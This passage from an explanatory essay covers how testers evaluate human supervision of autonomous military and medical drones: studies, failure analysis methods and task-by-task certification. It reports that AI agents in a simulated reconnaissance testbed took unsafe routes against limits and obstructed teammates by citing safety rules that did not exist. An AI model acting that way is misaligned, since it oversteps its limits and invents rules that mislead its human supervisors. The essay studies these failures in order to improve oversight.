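That is encouraging evidence that the soldiers could cope, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a machine's mistakes. People can keep their workload steady by checking less, and Military Times gives no figures for machine errors that the soldiers accepted or correct actions that they overrode. If missions grew harder over the two weeks, practice may also have hidden some of the added burden. The 13 soldiers operated one formation, so their results are not independent, and if they worked as a single team throughout, the study observed only one team. Military Times also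 points out that the study did not show that a working brigade could manoeuvre with autonomous machines.

A second study by the laboratory looked at autonomous reconnaissance and screening, in which a force watches for the enemy ahead of or beside the main body. It found that communications, shared understanding, mental workload and soldiers' trust in robots need more research. This need not contradict the first study, because workload may have been manageable for one formation in one simulation and still be an open question elsewhere, especially when an enemy is jamming radio links.

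Live trials have often been smaller still. The Army Research Laboratory reported on a week of live-fire gunnery in October 2018 in which two crews, one of soldiers and one of marines, worked with uncrewed vehicles. If both crews had caught an injected failure, the testers could have concluded with 95% confidence only that crews catch more than 22% of such failures. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, measured team trust during live gunnery at Fort Carson in 2020. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports objective and subjective measures, including workload estimates, from the person commanding the swarm in a DARPA field exercise at an Army urban training site. Results from one commander may depend as much on that person's skill as on the system's design.

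According to Military Times, two retired soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, want brigades to train with meaningful quantities of autonomous systems at their home bases and find failures there, before the machines reach the Army's combat training centres. If the brigades logged what the machines did and when soldiers intervened, testers would have results from hundreds of people instead of 13.

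### Finding team failures on paper

When each operator can be surprised only once, testers have to choose the surprise carefully. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to look for failures between person and machine during design. They give each its own observe-orient-decide-act cycle and study the points where the two cycles meet. The method has five steps:

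1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side.
2. Mark every point where an action by one becomes an observation for the other.
3. Go through a general list of possible failures at each point.
4. Describe each failure in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace its causes backwards and its effects forwards through the drawing.

Analysts use the general list to ask two questions about each exchange. The first is whether the person uses the output as the designer intended or, for example, falls into misuse or disuse. The second is how the machine's output might fail. Analysts check, for example, whether its errors form a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, whether a small change in input causes a large change in output, and whether performance declines gradually near the edge of the operating conditions.

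Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented air traffic control system that recommends where to put an aircraft in the landing sequence when it unexpectedly asks to land. They took the idea from a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In their analysis, the recommended sequence might keep changing or take the controller too long to understand. She might then ignore the software from then on, or follow its recommendations without understanding them. Working backwards, they find that unusual data or small changes in the input could cause either problem with the sequence.

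The same analysis could help the hospital. Suppose the drone recommends the school field when the estimated risk of missing the pad is above 10% and the pad when it is below. If gusts move the estimate between 9% and 11%, the recommendation will flip every few seconds. The engineers could prevent this by having the drone switch its recommendation to the school field at 12% and back to the pad only at 8%. They could also make the recommendation flip deliberately in a trial to find out whether operators wait, guess or stop using the software.

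Larwood and colleagues report no trial of their method, so it is unclear whether it finds failures that an experienced tester would miss. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a related method with a better record, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts ask what would happen if someone or something failed to give a command, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, kept it going too long, or stopped it too soon.

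The Department of Defense summarises a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory safety processes, but the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. Some handovers between the person and the machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to the person might not have been safe. The case does not show how many of these issues a second ordinary review would have found. STPA also gives no probabilities, and its results depend heavily on who carries it out.

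A simulation can suggest failures that analysts would not think of. Volkova's *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks and AI Mission Readiness* presents a testbed in which three AI agents fly a simulated reconnaissance drone. The agents act as pilot, navigator and photographer, each with its own goals. The testbed varies one factor at a time, such as the AI's autonomy, the operator's vigilance or the state of the radio, and scores every session for ten kinds of risk.

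In some sessions, the pilot agent took an efficient but unsafe route despite the navigator's limits. In others, agents followed the route but positioned themselves where a teammate could not do its job, sometimes citing safety rules that did not exist. Nobody had programmed them to obstruct each other. These failures would be good tests for a human supervisor, because an invented safety rule gives her a plausible reason to accept the wrong action.

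The numerical results are much weaker. Volkova made 22 comparisons with the language model Gemma-4 but tested only three for significance. Changing the fuel level reduced the risk of missed anomalies by 160.7% and raised the risk of inadequate supervision by 54.7%. The number of missed anomalies cannot fall by more than 100%, so the 160.7% must refer to some other scale, which Volkova does not explain. Her conclusion that no single measure protects against every failure is plausible, but several of the reversals behind it, including the one for operator expertise, were not tested for significance and could be due to chance. The testbed also represents the operator as a set of adjustable traits, so the results need checking with people.

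### Granting authority task by task

The Department of Defense suggests certifying autonomous systems for particular tasks, as instructors do with trainee pilots. A trainee may fly alone in clear weather before anyone lets her fly in cloud. In task-based certification, testers break a mission into smaller tasks, set measures for each, and let the machine do the ones it has shown it can do. They withhold the rest until they have enough evidence. The hospital's record after a year might look like this:

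| Task | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the route in light wind | 3,000 flights without a failure | Flies with nobody watching |
| Land at the clinic in light wind | 600 landings without a wrong choice, and a trial with supervisors | Lands by itself while an operator watches |
| Land at the clinic in strong wind | 3 wrong choices in 60 landings | Lands only when an operator approves |
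| Land in rain | None | Does not launch |

The rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.1% for the first record and below 0.5% for the second. In strong wind, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 14%. Every landing that an operator approves or rejects adds evidence, so the hospital can collect much of what it needs during normal deliveries.

However, those landings are mainly evidence about the drone. An operator who only supervises may stop looking, whereas one who approves each landing must at least press a button. The hospital therefore needs a new trial with injected failures before it moves a task from approval to supervision, no matter how good the drone's record is. The certificate should also state how many drones the operator may watch.

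Certifying tasks separately can also make a whole mission look safer than it is. If a mission has five tasks and the team succeeds at each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, the team completes only about 90% of missions. Tasks can also interfere with each other. A drone may pass separate tests of rerouting and landing but choose a new route that leaves too little charge for a second landing attempt. Testers therefore have to run complete missions too.

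The department also notes that realistic scenarios take time and money to build, and that experts may disagree about whether a machine has done a complicated task well. It suggests using the standards for human operators as a benchmark, but some of those standards may not suit a machine that does the task in a new way.

A system's authority also has to be removable, because further training can introduce new failures, as it did in the warehouse robot. If the hospital installs new landing software, the old version's 600 good landings don't show that the new one is reliable. The drone should go back to asking for approval until the new version has passed its own tests and the operators have practised with it.
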